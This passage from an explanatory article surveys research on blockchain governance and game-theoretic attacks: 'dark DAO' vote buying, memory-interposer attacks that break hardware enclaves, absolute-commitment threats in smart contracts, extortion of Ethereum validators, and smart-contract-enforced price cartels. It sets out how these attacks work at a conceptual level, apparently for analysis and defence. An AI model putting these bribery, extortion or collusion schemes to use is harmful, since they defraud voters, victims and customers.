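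The later version of the paper, *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, leaves out the prototype but keeps the result about the scale of bribery, which it still describes as a future risk. It also estimates the score from the voting records of 34 DAOs. Among the seven in its summary, the average score ranged from 0.54 at the lending service Aave, which corresponds to a largest bloc of about 69%, to 0.99 at the network Optimism, which corresponds to about 50%.

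The method makes some concentration inevitable, though, because it sorts voters into three groups. The largest group must hold at least a third of the tokens, and no DAO can score above 1.58. A simpler measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of holders who could together control the outcome. It was 24 at Arbitrum and 9 at Aave, which is better evidence that a briber could succeed by talking privately to a few holders.

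### The sceptics of 2018

According to CoinDesk's *The 'Dark DAO' Threat*, Griff Green of the Ethereum charity Giveth dismissed the original essay when it appeared because there were hardly any DAOs to attack. That objection has become much weaker, since DAO treasuries held more than $22 billion by August 2024.

Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the blockchain Tezos, gave a more lasting answer, arguing that the only real protection is to make sure the people who decide have enough to lose. Like open vote rental, a dark DAO removes that protection because the briber decides while the sellers bear any loss.

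The open vote markets are a better reason to doubt that dark DAOs will spread soon. LobbyFi sold votes on Arbitrum publicly, and a buyer who can buy votes there has little need for secret accounts and enclaves. Secrecy becomes useful when opponents are ready to respond, as they were when blockful ran for the Security Council.

### Looking for a hidden cartel

A dark DAO hides the bribes behind votes, but not necessarily the votes themselves. If the target DAO shows votes as they come in, its delegates can see a sudden rise in support for a proposal and, if there is still time, vote against it. They can't tell which votes the briber bought, though, so they can't ask the DAO to disregard them.

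An investigator who posed as a briber in the basic prototype would learn the addresses of the people who sold to him and how many votes each had. But he would learn nothing about sales to others, and his money would encourage more people to join. The sellers could also move their tokens to new accounts afterwards. Advertised bribes give a rough upper limit on the size of the operation, since $10,000 at $1 a vote can't buy more than 10,000 votes.

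Sapphire publishes the sender and recipient of every transaction, so an observer might connect activity there with votes cast soon afterwards. Austgen and colleagues left such clues out of their security analysis and suggested random delays as a remedy.

Failing to find a dark DAO is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially since an attempt that falls short of its threshold may leave no trace. Daian and his co-authors pointed out that someone who expects to lose a vote could run a dark DAO in favour of the other side and then use it to discredit the result. An operator could also prove that holders of at least 10% of the tokens had joined, without revealing who they were.

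### What happens when enclaves break

All of these designs depend on enclaves keeping their contents secret. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen and colleagues acknowledged that enclaves had leaked secrets before, but they expected people to use encumbered keys anyway because blockchain projects already relied on the hardware. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have made relying on it riskier.

Three of the attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use an interposer, a device that fits between a computer's memory and the slot that holds it. Enclaves encrypt the data they keep in memory, but on current servers, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same result. If a program stores a number from 0 to 15 at one address, an attacker who works out what each of the 16 encrypted results stands for can read every later value there without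 breaking the encryption. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this by watching the memory traffic. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker a way to reach the enclave's data.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. Later that month, The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail works on newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing under $1,000.

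WireTap shows the risk to a dark DAO most clearly. Within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek, the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key, which signs the proof that a program is running in a genuine enclave. Anyone with this key can run a program outside an enclave, where its data is visible, and still produce the proof. The researchers used forged proofs to obtain encryption keys from Phala and Secret, two networks that run private smart contracts, and could then decrypt contract data across each network.

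In the 2018 design, a seller could use the same trick on her own computer. She would fake the proof that she was running the buyer's wallet while knowing the secret key, then take the bribe and vote as she liked. Spending $1,000 on equipment makes no sense for a $5 bribe, but it could be profitable for a large holder or for someone who runs hundreds of fake wallets.

Sellers are also at risk, because anyone who breaks into an enclave that holds their keys can empty their accounts and read the list of people who sold votes. A single successful attack could therefore destroy fair exchange, bounded scope and opacity.

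Whether these attacks would work on the Sapphire prototype depends partly on the processors its operators use. An older version of Intel's enclaves, made for personal computers, resisted them because its encryption changed every time the program wrote to memory. *TEE Anchor* cites performance as part of the reason that version was discontinued, and says there is no realistic prospect of a robust hardware fix as of 2026.

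The manufacturers don't promise a fix either. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement restates that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre may accept this, but it is much less reassuring to members of an anonymous cartel, who don't know who has access to the machines.

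Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These processors derive their attestation keys from the seed, so an attacker who has it can forge proofs.

For some uses, the *Liquefaction* wallet can limit the damage by splitting the key between the enclave and the owner, who supplies her half only when she wants to make a payment. This wouldn't work for a vote sale, because the seller could take the bribe and then withhold her half. *TEE Anchor* proposes defending against physical attacks by having organisations vouch for enclaves. That could suit a company, but a dark DAO would then depend on an identifiable organisation, which the police could question and the DAO's members would have to trust.

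## Threats that a program carries out

A token holder loses nothing by turning down a dark DAO's offer, but the target of a threat loses something whether she gives in or refuses. Someone who offers an ordinary bribe pays when it works, whereas someone who makes a threat suffers a loss from carrying it out only when it has failed.

More certain enforcement makes a threat cheaper. If the target is sure the punishment will follow, and giving in would harm her less than the punishment, she gives in, and the threatener pays only fees and the cost of tying up some money. A P + epsilon bribe also costs almost nothing when it works, but it needs a group of voters, while a threat can work on one person.

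### The coin game

Landis and Schwartzbach use a game in which player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1. If she keeps it, he can destroy them both. The coin is worth 1 to either player. Suppose that each would lose 100 if he destroyed them.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| She gives him the coin | 1 | 0 |
| She keeps it and he does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| She keeps it and he destroys them both | −100 | −100 |

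If neither can make a commitment, she keeps the coin because she knows he will then prefer a payoff of 0 to one of −100. He gets 0 and she gets 1.

Now suppose he starts a program that he can't switch off and that destroys them both unless the coin arrives by noon. She has to choose between 0 and −100, so she hands over the coin, the program destroys nothing, and the payoffs become (1, 0). He has gained 1 and she has lost 1 compared with what they would have had if he couldn't have made the commitment.

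### Contracts as cuts in a tree

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a game as a tree whose branches are the players' possible moves. A contract removes some of its owner's branches but must leave at least one at each of the owner's decisions. It must also remove the same branches at decisions the owner can't tell apart, so the owner can't program a response to something they won't observe.

Choosing a contract then becomes a new move at the start of the game. In the coin game, player 1 has one decision with two branches, which gives him three possible contracts:

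- He cuts nothing. She keeps the coin, and he gets 0.
- He cuts "destroy". She keeps the coin, and he gets 0.
- He cuts "do nothing". She gives him the coin, and he gets 1.

He chooses the third. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the strategy that serves him best, given that the follower will then make her best response. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a dominant firm that commits to a plan before its rival responds. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that giving one player a contract produces exactly this equilibrium.

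If both players have contracts, the leader's contract can refer to the follower's. The leader commits to a rule that sets his response to each strategy the follower might commit to, and she picks the strategy that is best for her under that rule. The result, a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, gives the leader more power because he can punish the follower for what she commits to as well as for what she does.

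Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if its maker can't revoke it and it can depend on the content of other players' commitments. They illustrate it with the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if a strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate may deter an enemy, even though retaliation would come too late to save anyone. But if the enemy can read the letter, it can order its own submarines, before the letter is written, to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister would then bring on an attack by ordering retaliation, but would have no deterrent without that order.

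A Stackelberg attack uses an absolute commitment to change a game's equilibrium in the attacker's favour. Commitment folk theorems show that the same kind of commitment can support cooperation, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the power to make credible commitments may also lead to credible threats and extortion.

### Finding what the first committer can force

Listing every contract soon becomes impossible. A player with ten two-way decisions has 3^10, or 59,049, possible contracts. If the other player has as many, a leader's rule must specify a response to each of them, so the number of possible rules has more than 280,000 digits.

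Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a much faster method for games in which two players have contracts and everyone can see all earlier moves. It works backwards from the ends of the game and keeps a list, at each point, of the outcomes that the leader can force. In the simplified version for two players by Landis and Schwartzbach, the steps are:

1. At an end of the game, the list contains only that outcome.
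2. At one of the leader's decisions, combine the lists from both branches. Then add any later outcome that the follower prefers to something already on the combined list.
3. At one of the follower's decisions, keep an outcome from one branch only if the other branch's list contains something she likes less.
4. At the start of the game, the leader picks his favourite outcome from the list.

In the second step, the leader uses a threat to make the follower commit to a move she wouldn't otherwise make. In the third, he gets her to take one branch by threatening a worse outcome on the other.

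Player 1 makes the last decision in the coin game, and the list of outcomes there contains both "he does nothing" and "he destroys them both". At Player 2's earlier decision, giving up the coin stays on the list because destruction is worse for her, and keeping it safely stays because giving it up is worse for her. Destruction drops off because nothing on the other branch is worse for her. Player 1 can therefore force either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and he picks (1, 0), where she gives up the coin.

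The number of steps grows with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number of endings. A game with 1,000 points and 500 endings takes on the order of 500,000 steps.

### Games that commitments can't change

A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium outcomes stay the same when players can make absolute commitments, whatever order they commit in. The coin game is not resilient. A game is resilient if its equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome, because nobody can gain from a threat.

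If there are only two players and both can see all earlier moves, a designer can check easily by running the method twice, once with each player as leader, and seeing whether the outcome changes. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for such problems and doubt that one exists.

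Checking whether a contract can help a player is already hard in a three-player game where one player can commit and some moves are hidden. Landis and Schwartzbach proved this with a construction by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach that turns a logic circuit into a game. The committer sets the circuit's switches and gets 1 if the output is "true" and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether a contract can help the committer then requires deciding whether any setting of the switches makes the output "true". This is circuit satisfiability, a standard hard problem.

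These results describe the worst cases, and people can still analyse a small contract by hand. Attackers also face difficulty in finding a profitable commitment, but they need only one, while a designer who wants to promise safety has to rule out all of them.

Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it stays resilient when fewer can, but the reverse doesn't hold. In one of their examples, Anna goes left or right. Carl moves next if she goes left, and Ben if she goes right. The numbers below follow the preferences in the example.

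| Anna's move | Next move | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Carl goes left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Left | Carl goes right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Ben goes left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Ben goes right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, Anna goes right and Ben goes left, and the payoffs are 3 for Anna, 4 for Ben and 4 for Carl. Giving only one player a contract doesn't change this outcome. But if Anna commits first and Ben second, she can commit to going left unless Ben commits to going right. If she went left, Carl would go right, leaving Ben with 1. Ben therefore commits to going right and gets 2, while Anna gets 4.

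If Carl can commit before either of them, he can protect Ben by promising to go left if Anna makes her threat. Ben would then get 3 by defying her, and she would get 2 instead of 3, so she doesn't make the threat. If Carl commits last, he can't help, because once Ben has defied Anna, Carl does better to go right and take 3. Ben knows this, so he gives in. The proof also depends on the fact that a player who is added in last place can't rescue the target of a threat, so a game that is open to attack with fewer committers is still open with more.

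### A seller who forces a false complaint

Two published escrow schemes for safe trade between strangers show the difference that resilience makes. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes one for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the file, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that would differ for any other file. Seller and buyer each put down a deposit, and the buyer also pays the price into the contract. After delivery, the buyer accepts the file or disputes it.

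If the buyer accepts the file, both parties get their deposits back and the seller receives the price. If she disputes it, the contract checks the file against the hash. If they don't match, the seller loses his deposit and the buyer gets her money back; otherwise, she loses her deposit and the seller still receives the price.

Suppose the file is worth 150 to the buyer, the price is 100 and each deposit is 20.

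| What happens | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Right file, she accepts | 50 | 100 |
| Right file, she disputes | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong file, she accepts | −100 | 100 |
| Wrong file, she disputes | 0 | −20 |

Without other contracts, the buyer and seller are both honest. She would dispute a wrong file, so he sends the right one and she accepts it. But Landis and Schwartzbach found that a seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If she refuses, she gets 0. If she obeys, she receives the right file, falsely disputes it and loses her deposit, but still comes out 30 ahead. She therefore obeys, which leaves her 20 worse off than an honest sale would have.

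The attack works only because the buyer can also use a smart contract to make a binding commitment. If she couldn't, she would accept the right file as soon as it arrived, because 50 is better than 30. The seller would know this, so he would have nothing to demand with his threat.

The seller gains no money from the attack, so it is closer to sabotage than to extortion. He gets 100 either way, and the contract burns what is left of the buyer's deposit after fees. A seller who cared only about money would have no reason to attack, and he would lose his deposit and the sale if the buyer refused. The result depends on an assumption about motive. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls it weakly malicious behaviour, in which a player who would earn the same from two outcomes prefers the one that is worse for the others. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari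 had warned that their analysis didn't cover people who accept a loss to harm someone else, but this seller loses nothing if the buyer gives in.

A deposit above 50 would defeat this version of the threat, because obeying would leave the buyer with less than 0. But in the full scheme, the seller can also send an unreadable string, and if the buyer reports it, the contract burns her payment and both deposits. With a deposit of 60, a false complaint would cost her 10 overall, while refusing would cost her at least the 100 she had paid.

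*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes the other scheme, which is for physical goods that a program can't check. The buyer puts the price in escrow. If she disputes delivery, she puts down a wager. The seller can then let her have a refund, or match the wager and send the case to an arbiter. The winner gets the price and their own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

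Let *x* be the price and γ the arbiter's error rate. Both sides do best by being honest if the wager is between *x*γ/(1−γ) and *x*(1−γ)/γ. For a price of 100 and an arbiter who is wrong 10% of the time, any wager between about 11 and 900 works. At an error rate of 40%, the range shrinks to about 67 to 150, and at 50% it disappears.

With a wager of 100, a 10% error rate and goods worth 150 to the buyer, the average payoffs that matter for a threat are:

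| What happens | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Goods arrive, she accepts | 50 | 100 |
| Goods arrive, she disputes and he contests | −30 | 80 |
| No goods, she disputes and he contests | −20 | −80 |

The seller's worst threat is to keep the goods and fight the buyer's complaint, which would cost her 20 on average. Obeying him would cost her 30, so she refuses. If the goods were worth 200 to her, she would get 20 by obeying and would give in. But the seller would still earn 80 instead of 100, because the arbiter sometimes rules against him by mistake, and even a weakly malicious seller won't give up 20 to hurt her.

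The arbiter's mistakes therefore help protect the buyer. The scheme's disadvantage is that it brings back a judge whom both sides must trust to be right more often than wrong.

### Threats against validators

Threats also work on groups, though the members' choices then depend on one another. In the attack on Ethereum that Sarenche and colleagues describe, the proposer wants the previous committee to ignore the newest block and vote for the one before it, and threatens to leave out the votes of members who don't. Part of a voter's reward, *r*, depends on the next block including her vote.

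| | She obeys | She votes honestly |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | *r* | 0 |
| The attack fails | 0 | 0 |

A voter who expects the attack to succeed will obey. If enough other voters are honest to defeat it, she gets nothing whether she obeys or refuses, so the whole committee refusing is also an equilibrium.

In a stronger version, the attacker threatens that anyone who disobeys will also lose her reward in a later slot, when the attacker is due to propose again. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of serving on that later committee, so obeying earns her another *r*/32 on average. This gain is tiny, but she gets it whether the attack succeeds or fails, so obeying is now always better than disobeying.

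One threat can also work backward through several slots. The last group of voters obeys to get its reward, so the proposer before them obeys to get their votes, and so on. A row of empty blocks then replaces several full ones. If the attack succeeds, it harms the proposers whose blocks disappear and the people whose transactions were in them, but the voters who obey lose nothing.

Extortion for money also needs a believable promise, because a victim won't pay if she expects the attacker to harm her anyway. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which models criminals who lock a victim's files, concludes that rational victims pay only if they think they have a good chance of getting the files back. Criminals therefore need a reputation for keeping their word, but a smart contract can make a stranger's promise just as believable.

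*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models how an attacker could extort a validator after stealing its signing key, which has to stay online, but not the separate key that withdraws its stake. The attacker can't withdraw the stake, but can sign conflicting messages that get the validator slashed. Under the rules in 2023, slashing took at least 1/32 of the stake, and more if the network had recently slashed many other validators. An operator who ran a sixth of all validators and lost control of them together could have lost half of their stake to that extra penalty alone.

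The attacker could offer to leave the validator alone in return for a ransom, but he would still have the key and could soon demand more. A contract that pays him only after the validator has left Ethereum without being slashed is safer for both sides. Anyone can see that the validator has left, and the attacker can't reverse the exit. Ethereum can still slash a validator that is waiting to leave, so if the contract pays out as soon as someone signs the exit message, the attacker can take the ransom and then get the validator slashed anyway.

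Bhudia and colleagues described a model, not an actual case. They pointed out that a victim could respond with her own contract offering less, so the attacker might not get the full amount the victim was willing to pay. A reliable contract leaves this victim better off than an unreliable one, but it also makes extortion more profitable, which is bad for future victims.

### Who commits first

On a blockchain, the player whose transaction reaches the ledger first commits first. Landis and Schwartzbach treat this order as random, so a resilient game must pass the test in every order. In practice, block proposers choose the order of transactions, so a threatener might be able to pay to have its transaction placed first.

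Who wins the coin game depends on who commits first. If player 2 does, she can lock her coin in a contract that won't release it for a year. Player 1's program could then only destroy them both, so he doesn't start it, and she keeps the coin. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) gives a less violent example, in which two people try to influence a third by choosing what to reveal. The order in which they commit can create a credible threat, even if the order in which they reveal information stays the same.

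Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to commit first never hurts a player, because he can always deploy an empty contract. But this assumes that he knows he is first. Kokotajlo warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that people who see the advantage may rush to commit too soon, with disastrous results. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. The same thing happens in the coin game if she locks up the coin just as he starts the program.

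A shared ledger can prevent some of these crashes. It puts transactions in order, so a program can check whether the other player has already committed and cancel itself if so. The players would still race to commit first, but the loser could give way. This doesn't help with commitments made outside the ledger, or with a threatener who leaves out the check, hoping the other side will include one.

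### Whether the target reads the threat

A threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. If player 2 never looks at the ledger, she keeps the coin and the program destroys both players, so player 1 has no reason to start the program unless he expects her to look. A player who could prove that she never reads such messages would be safe, but this is hard to prove when the ledger is public and the threatener can contact her directly.

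An absolute commitment also needs one program to read another. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. Landis and Schwartzbach argue that the threatener can avoid this problem by demanding that the target deploy one particular program. His own program then only has to check that the deployed text matches the text he demanded.

Other papers raise more practical problems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a commitment made in code is less reliable if others can't inspect all the code, or if its owner can change it after they inspect it. Both problems are smaller for ordinary smart contracts, whose code is normally public and fixed, than for software on a private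 computer.

The attacks may also require capabilities that current blockchains lack. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a row of sellers with identical goods. The goods are worth 1 to a buyer, who loses 10% of their value each time she moves on to the next seller. Normally the first seller can charge about 0.10. With an absolute commitment, he commits to giving his goods away unless every other seller commits to charging 1. The others comply, so the buyer cannot find a lower price elsewhere and the first seller collects the full 1 from her.

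The sellers stand for block proposers who carry out a customer's currency trade. The other sellers earn nothing whether they obey or not, so the first seller might have to add a small payment to ensure they obey. Landis and Schwartzbach said that nobody could feasibly deploy the attack at the time, partly because most blockchains offered programs only a limited set of instructions. They published it hoping that people would find a defence before the attack became feasible.

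### Refusing in advance

A target can also protect herself by making it known that she never gives in. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of a child who won't hand over lunch money because doing so would invite more bullying. This works when the stakes are small and the same people meet repeatedly, but less well against a single large threat from a stranger, when giving in would hurt her much less than the punishment and the two may never meet again.

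A contract can replace the reputation, as when player 2 locks up her coin. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a threatener gains nothing by punishing people who have already committed to resist, so he will threaten only those who haven't. But it concedes that this argument is incomplete, because both sides might commit before either looks at what the other has done.

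Committing early to refuse may not protect a target, because an absolute commitment can punish the refusal itself. In the submarine story, the enemy promises to attack if the prime minister orders retaliation. Once such a threat is in place, committing to resist guarantees the punishment. A refusal protects the target only if she commits to it before the threat is made and the threatener can see that she has.

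### Stopping the program

People can sometimes undo what a program has done. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took ether worth about $60 million. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft, while others kept the old one, which became Ethereum Classic. The target of a threat can't count on such a reversal, because thousands of people would have to agree to it, and few threats will be large enough to persuade them.

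The more important limit is that a smart contract controls only what is on the ledger. It can burn or transfer money, but it can't break a window or launch a missile. Threats like these have to be carried out by the person who makes them, and the contract can only impose a financial penalty for failing to do so. In Sarenche and colleagues' attack, for example, the proposer earns a little from every vote it includes, so voters would normally expect it to include them all. To make its threat to exclude disobedient votes believable, the proposer puts down a deposit larger than those earnings, which a contract burns if any disobedient votes are included. A service called restaking could even let the proposer use coins it has already staked for another purpose as the deposit.

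The deposit must exceed what the punishment would cost the threatener. A man who threatens damage that would cost him $30 to carry out needs to lock up a little more than $30 and needs an oracle to report whether he did the damage. He gets the deposit back if the target gives in. In the coin game, player 1 would have to lock up more than 100 to win a coin worth 1. A deposit therefore works best for punishments that cost the threatener little, such as leaving out votes.

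## Cartels and collusion held together by code

A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to keep prices high. Its members willingly risk their own money, and the agreement harms their customers. Cartels are often hard to hold together because each member can earn more by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce the pact against a member who does. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019), by the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, cites research showing that about half of cartels end because of internal conflicts.

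### A deposit larger than the gain from cheating

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs $6 a unit to make. Each week 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheaper firm, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. Each firm can charge $10 or $9. Each cell lists firm A's weekly profit first, then firm B's.

| | B charges $10 | B charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $10 | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
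| A charges $9 | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

Each firm does better at $9 whatever the other does, so both charge $9 and earn $150.

Now suppose each firm locks $160 in a contract that pays the deposit to the other firm if the depositor charges less than $10 that week.

| | B charges $10 | B charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $10 | 200, 200 | 160, 140 |
| A charges $9 | 140, 160 | 150, 150 |

Charging $10 is now each firm's best choice whatever the other does. The firms get their deposits back, and their customers pay $100 a week more in total.

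Any deposit above $100, the gain from undercutting, makes the high price an equilibrium. But with a deposit of $120, a firm that expected its rival to charge $9 would still charge $9 too, because it would earn $150 instead of $120. Only a deposit above $150 rules out the low price. The deposit must also cover everything a firm can gain by cheating before the contract detects it. If the contract checks prices only every four weeks, a firm can gain $400 by cheating, so the deposit must be more than $400.

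Schrepel describes a similar cartel of four companies that each pay in ten tokens, which a contract redistributes according to how each company behaves. The contract can fine only the company that cheats, whereas the usual punishment, a price war, also hurts the members that kept to the agreement. But Schrepel cites evidence that cartels are less stable after they have punished a member, so the fine probably works best when the threat of it is enough to prevent cheating.

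### Prices that the contract can't see

The contract needs data on what each firm charged. An oracle can read prices on a shop's website, but companies usually keep the prices they charge one another private. Firm B could list its product at $10 and secretly refund $1.50 to each buyer, and the contract would still return the firm's deposit.

The members could track sales instead of prices. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian describes a contract that penalises a member for departing from its agreed market share. But a firm may gain customers because its product has improved, and a firm that is cheating has an incentive to report false sales figures.

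Members also have to agree in advance on how the program will respond when the market changes. If customers will no longer pay more than $9.50, the firms sell nothing at $10, but the first to cut its price loses its deposit. Members of an ordinary cartel could meet and choose a new price. Schrepel suggests that a cartel could leave some matters outside the program, though it would then lose guaranteed automatic enforcement for them.

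### How shared records help both cartels and newcomers

Shared records can help firms collude even if nobody writes a cartel contract. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to answer a price cut with a price war. In the example without deposits, a firm that undercuts the others gains $100 in the first week and then loses $50 in each week of the war, so a war of more than two weeks is enough to deter undercutting.

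Colluding firms have trouble knowing when one of them has cheated. Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He summarise their model of this problem in VoxEU's *Blockchain smart contracts and information*. A firm that gets no customers can't tell whether demand has dried up or a rival has taken them all. If it never responds, its rival can cheat freely, but if it always responds, price wars break out even when everyone is honest. For example, if the market is empty one week in ten and each empty week sets off a three-week price war, honest firms will spend three weeks in every thirteen in a price war.

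A blockchain can reduce a cartel member's uncertainty about why its sales fell. For a contract to pay on delivery, the people who keep the ledger have to agree on whether the goods arrived, so they need information about the transaction. If the sellers help keep the ledger, they also learn about demand across the market. A firm can then recognise a week when there were no customers, and start a price war only if a rival cheats.

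The same records make it easier for new firms to compete. Suppose customers value the product at $10 but think a new seller has a 50% chance of being a fraud. They would pay at most $5 in advance, which is less than the $6 it costs to make. If a contract pays the seller only on proof of delivery, the newcomer can charge $8 and undercut both existing firms, while a fraud gains nothing by imitating it. Pike (2018), in *Blockchain Technology and Competition Policy*, also expected the technology to help small firms by giving them a trusted way to trade with consumers.

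Cong and He conclude that customers could end up better or worse off. They suggest separating the people who maintain the blockchain's records from those who sell on it, so that sellers can't use the information to collude.

### Bidders who agree to stop bidding

Bids are easier to prove to a cartel contract in a blockchain's own markets, because the ledger records them. Users compete for space in the next block by offering tips to the miner who assembles it (on Ethereum, now a validator). *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how one user's absolute commitment can turn these bidders into a cartel.

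Suppose three users each want one of two places in a block. They value a place at $4, $6 and $10, and each knows the others' valuations. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. Normally the $6 and $10 users each bid just over $4 to beat the $4 user, and the miner collects about $8.

Now the $10 user commits first. Her contract bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less. Otherwise it bids just over $4, as before. If they comply, she gets one place nearly free and the miner picks one of the other two at random for the second. The table shows each person's average gain, including when the $4 user commits first instead.

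| | Ordinary auction | $10 user leads | $4 user leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 user | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $6 user | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $10 user | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Miner | 8 | about 0 | about 0 |

When the $10 user leads, all three users gain at the miner's expense. The total falls from 16 to 15, because the second place sometimes goes to the user who values it at only $4.

Landis and Schwartzbach say that the attack benefits all the bidders, but one of their examples is an exception, and so is the last column here. The $4 user threatens to bid just over $6, more than the place is worth to him. That would shut out the $6 user and force the $10 user to pay about $6, leaving her with a gain of $4. The $6 and $10 users therefore both accept the lottery, although the $10 user does worse in it than in the ordinary auction.

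If the $6 user leads, the attack fails, because the $10 user gains 6 from an ordinary auction and only 5 on average from the lottery. In a larger auction, the leader can win over such users by guaranteeing them places. Let *n* users compete for *m* places, with *k* places guaranteed, including the leader's own. Let *H* be the *k*-th highest value that any user puts on a place, and *L* the highest value among the users who would lose an ordinary auction. Ignoring Ethereum's compulsory base fee, the attack works if

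*H*/*L* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*)

With 100 places and 10 guarantees, *H* can be up to 5.5 times *L* if there are 120 users, but only up to 1.9 times *L* if there are 200, so the attack works best when the network isn't too crowded. Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that if users' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the attack almost always works when users outnumber places by less than 53%. But the users in the lottery who most want a place would then gain very little by complying, and anyone who dislikes gambling might refuse.

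The attack also faces practical obstacles. Making the commitment requires its own transaction, which can cost as much as the one the user wanted to send. In an earlier version of the work, Landis and Schwartzbach suggested using one contract for many blocks or putting it on a cheaper blockchain. On Ethereum, the attack would save users only the tip, because they would still have to pay the base fee, which the network destroys. In the model, the miner accepts the highest tips, however small, but a miner who could commit first might refuse any tip below a minimum.

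### A cartel that pays only one member

In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, the sellers form the cartel. The first block producer forces its rivals to keep their prices high, and only the first producer profits. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that if it has to pay rivals to obey, it could pay one obedient rival, chosen at random, instead of all of them. With 20 rivals, a single payment of $20 gives each an average gain of $1.

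Block producers can already profit from customers' trades through a sandwich attack. The producer buys just before the customer, which pushes the price up to the highest she has said she will accept, and sells right after. Some of the money she loses goes to fees or to other users of the exchange. With absolute commitments, the customer would pay the producer directly, so the producer could keep all of it.

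Miners may already restrict competition without any contract. Landis and Schwartzbach cite Lehar and Parlour, who found that Bitcoin blocks sometimes had unused space even though transactions were waiting. This suggests that miners were limiting space to keep fees high.

### Secrecy and evidence

Schrepel argues that a blockchain makes a cartel more visible to its members and less visible to outsiders. Pseudonyms hide the firms' identities on a public blockchain, and outsiders may not know that a private one exists.

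Smart contracts could weaken leniency programmes, which waive or reduce the fine of a cartel member who reports the others. Schrepel cites OECD figures in which leniency applications accounted for up to 80% of the cartels detected in the EU. Members who trust the contract and feel safe from detection have less reason to confess. A member who can read only part of a private ledger also has less evidence to offer.

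But a public contract can itself be evidence, because it records the terms, the deposits and any penalties, and the members can't delete it. Investigators still have to connect the accounts to real companies, which they may be able to do by seizing computers in a raid.

A private blockchain lets its owner delete the evidence, but an owner with that power may also be able to change the rules or take back a deposit. The cartel could require everyone's consent for changes, but then any member could stop the others from deleting the records. A member could also keep a copy and hand it to the authorities.

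A smart contract cannot hide the high prices that a cartel's customers pay. Schrepel accepts that an effective cartel leaves traces in the market and recommends that authorities look for them instead of waiting for confessions. He expects blockchain to make cartels more common and more profitable, but they may not last longer, because members could program their contracts to dissolve the cartel at the first sign of trouble.

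Authorities also seem to find cases without leniency applications. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes only 11% of enforcement actions in 2025 to leniency or immunity applications, compared with 32% to complaints and 25% to the authorities' own initiative. The origin of another 29% was unknown. These figures may include cases other than cartels, so they don't show that leniency has become less important for finding cartels.

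### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have mostly studied the problem and issued warnings. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, heard from experts in June 2018 and published another paper in 2020, according to its *Blockchain and competition policy* page. India's competition authority advised developers not to design smart contracts that enforce collusion, and to ensure that a blockchain's governance could accommodate the authority's orders. It described its discussion paper as an intellectual exercise rather than a regulatory one, according to Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Blockchain technology on the CCI's radar*.

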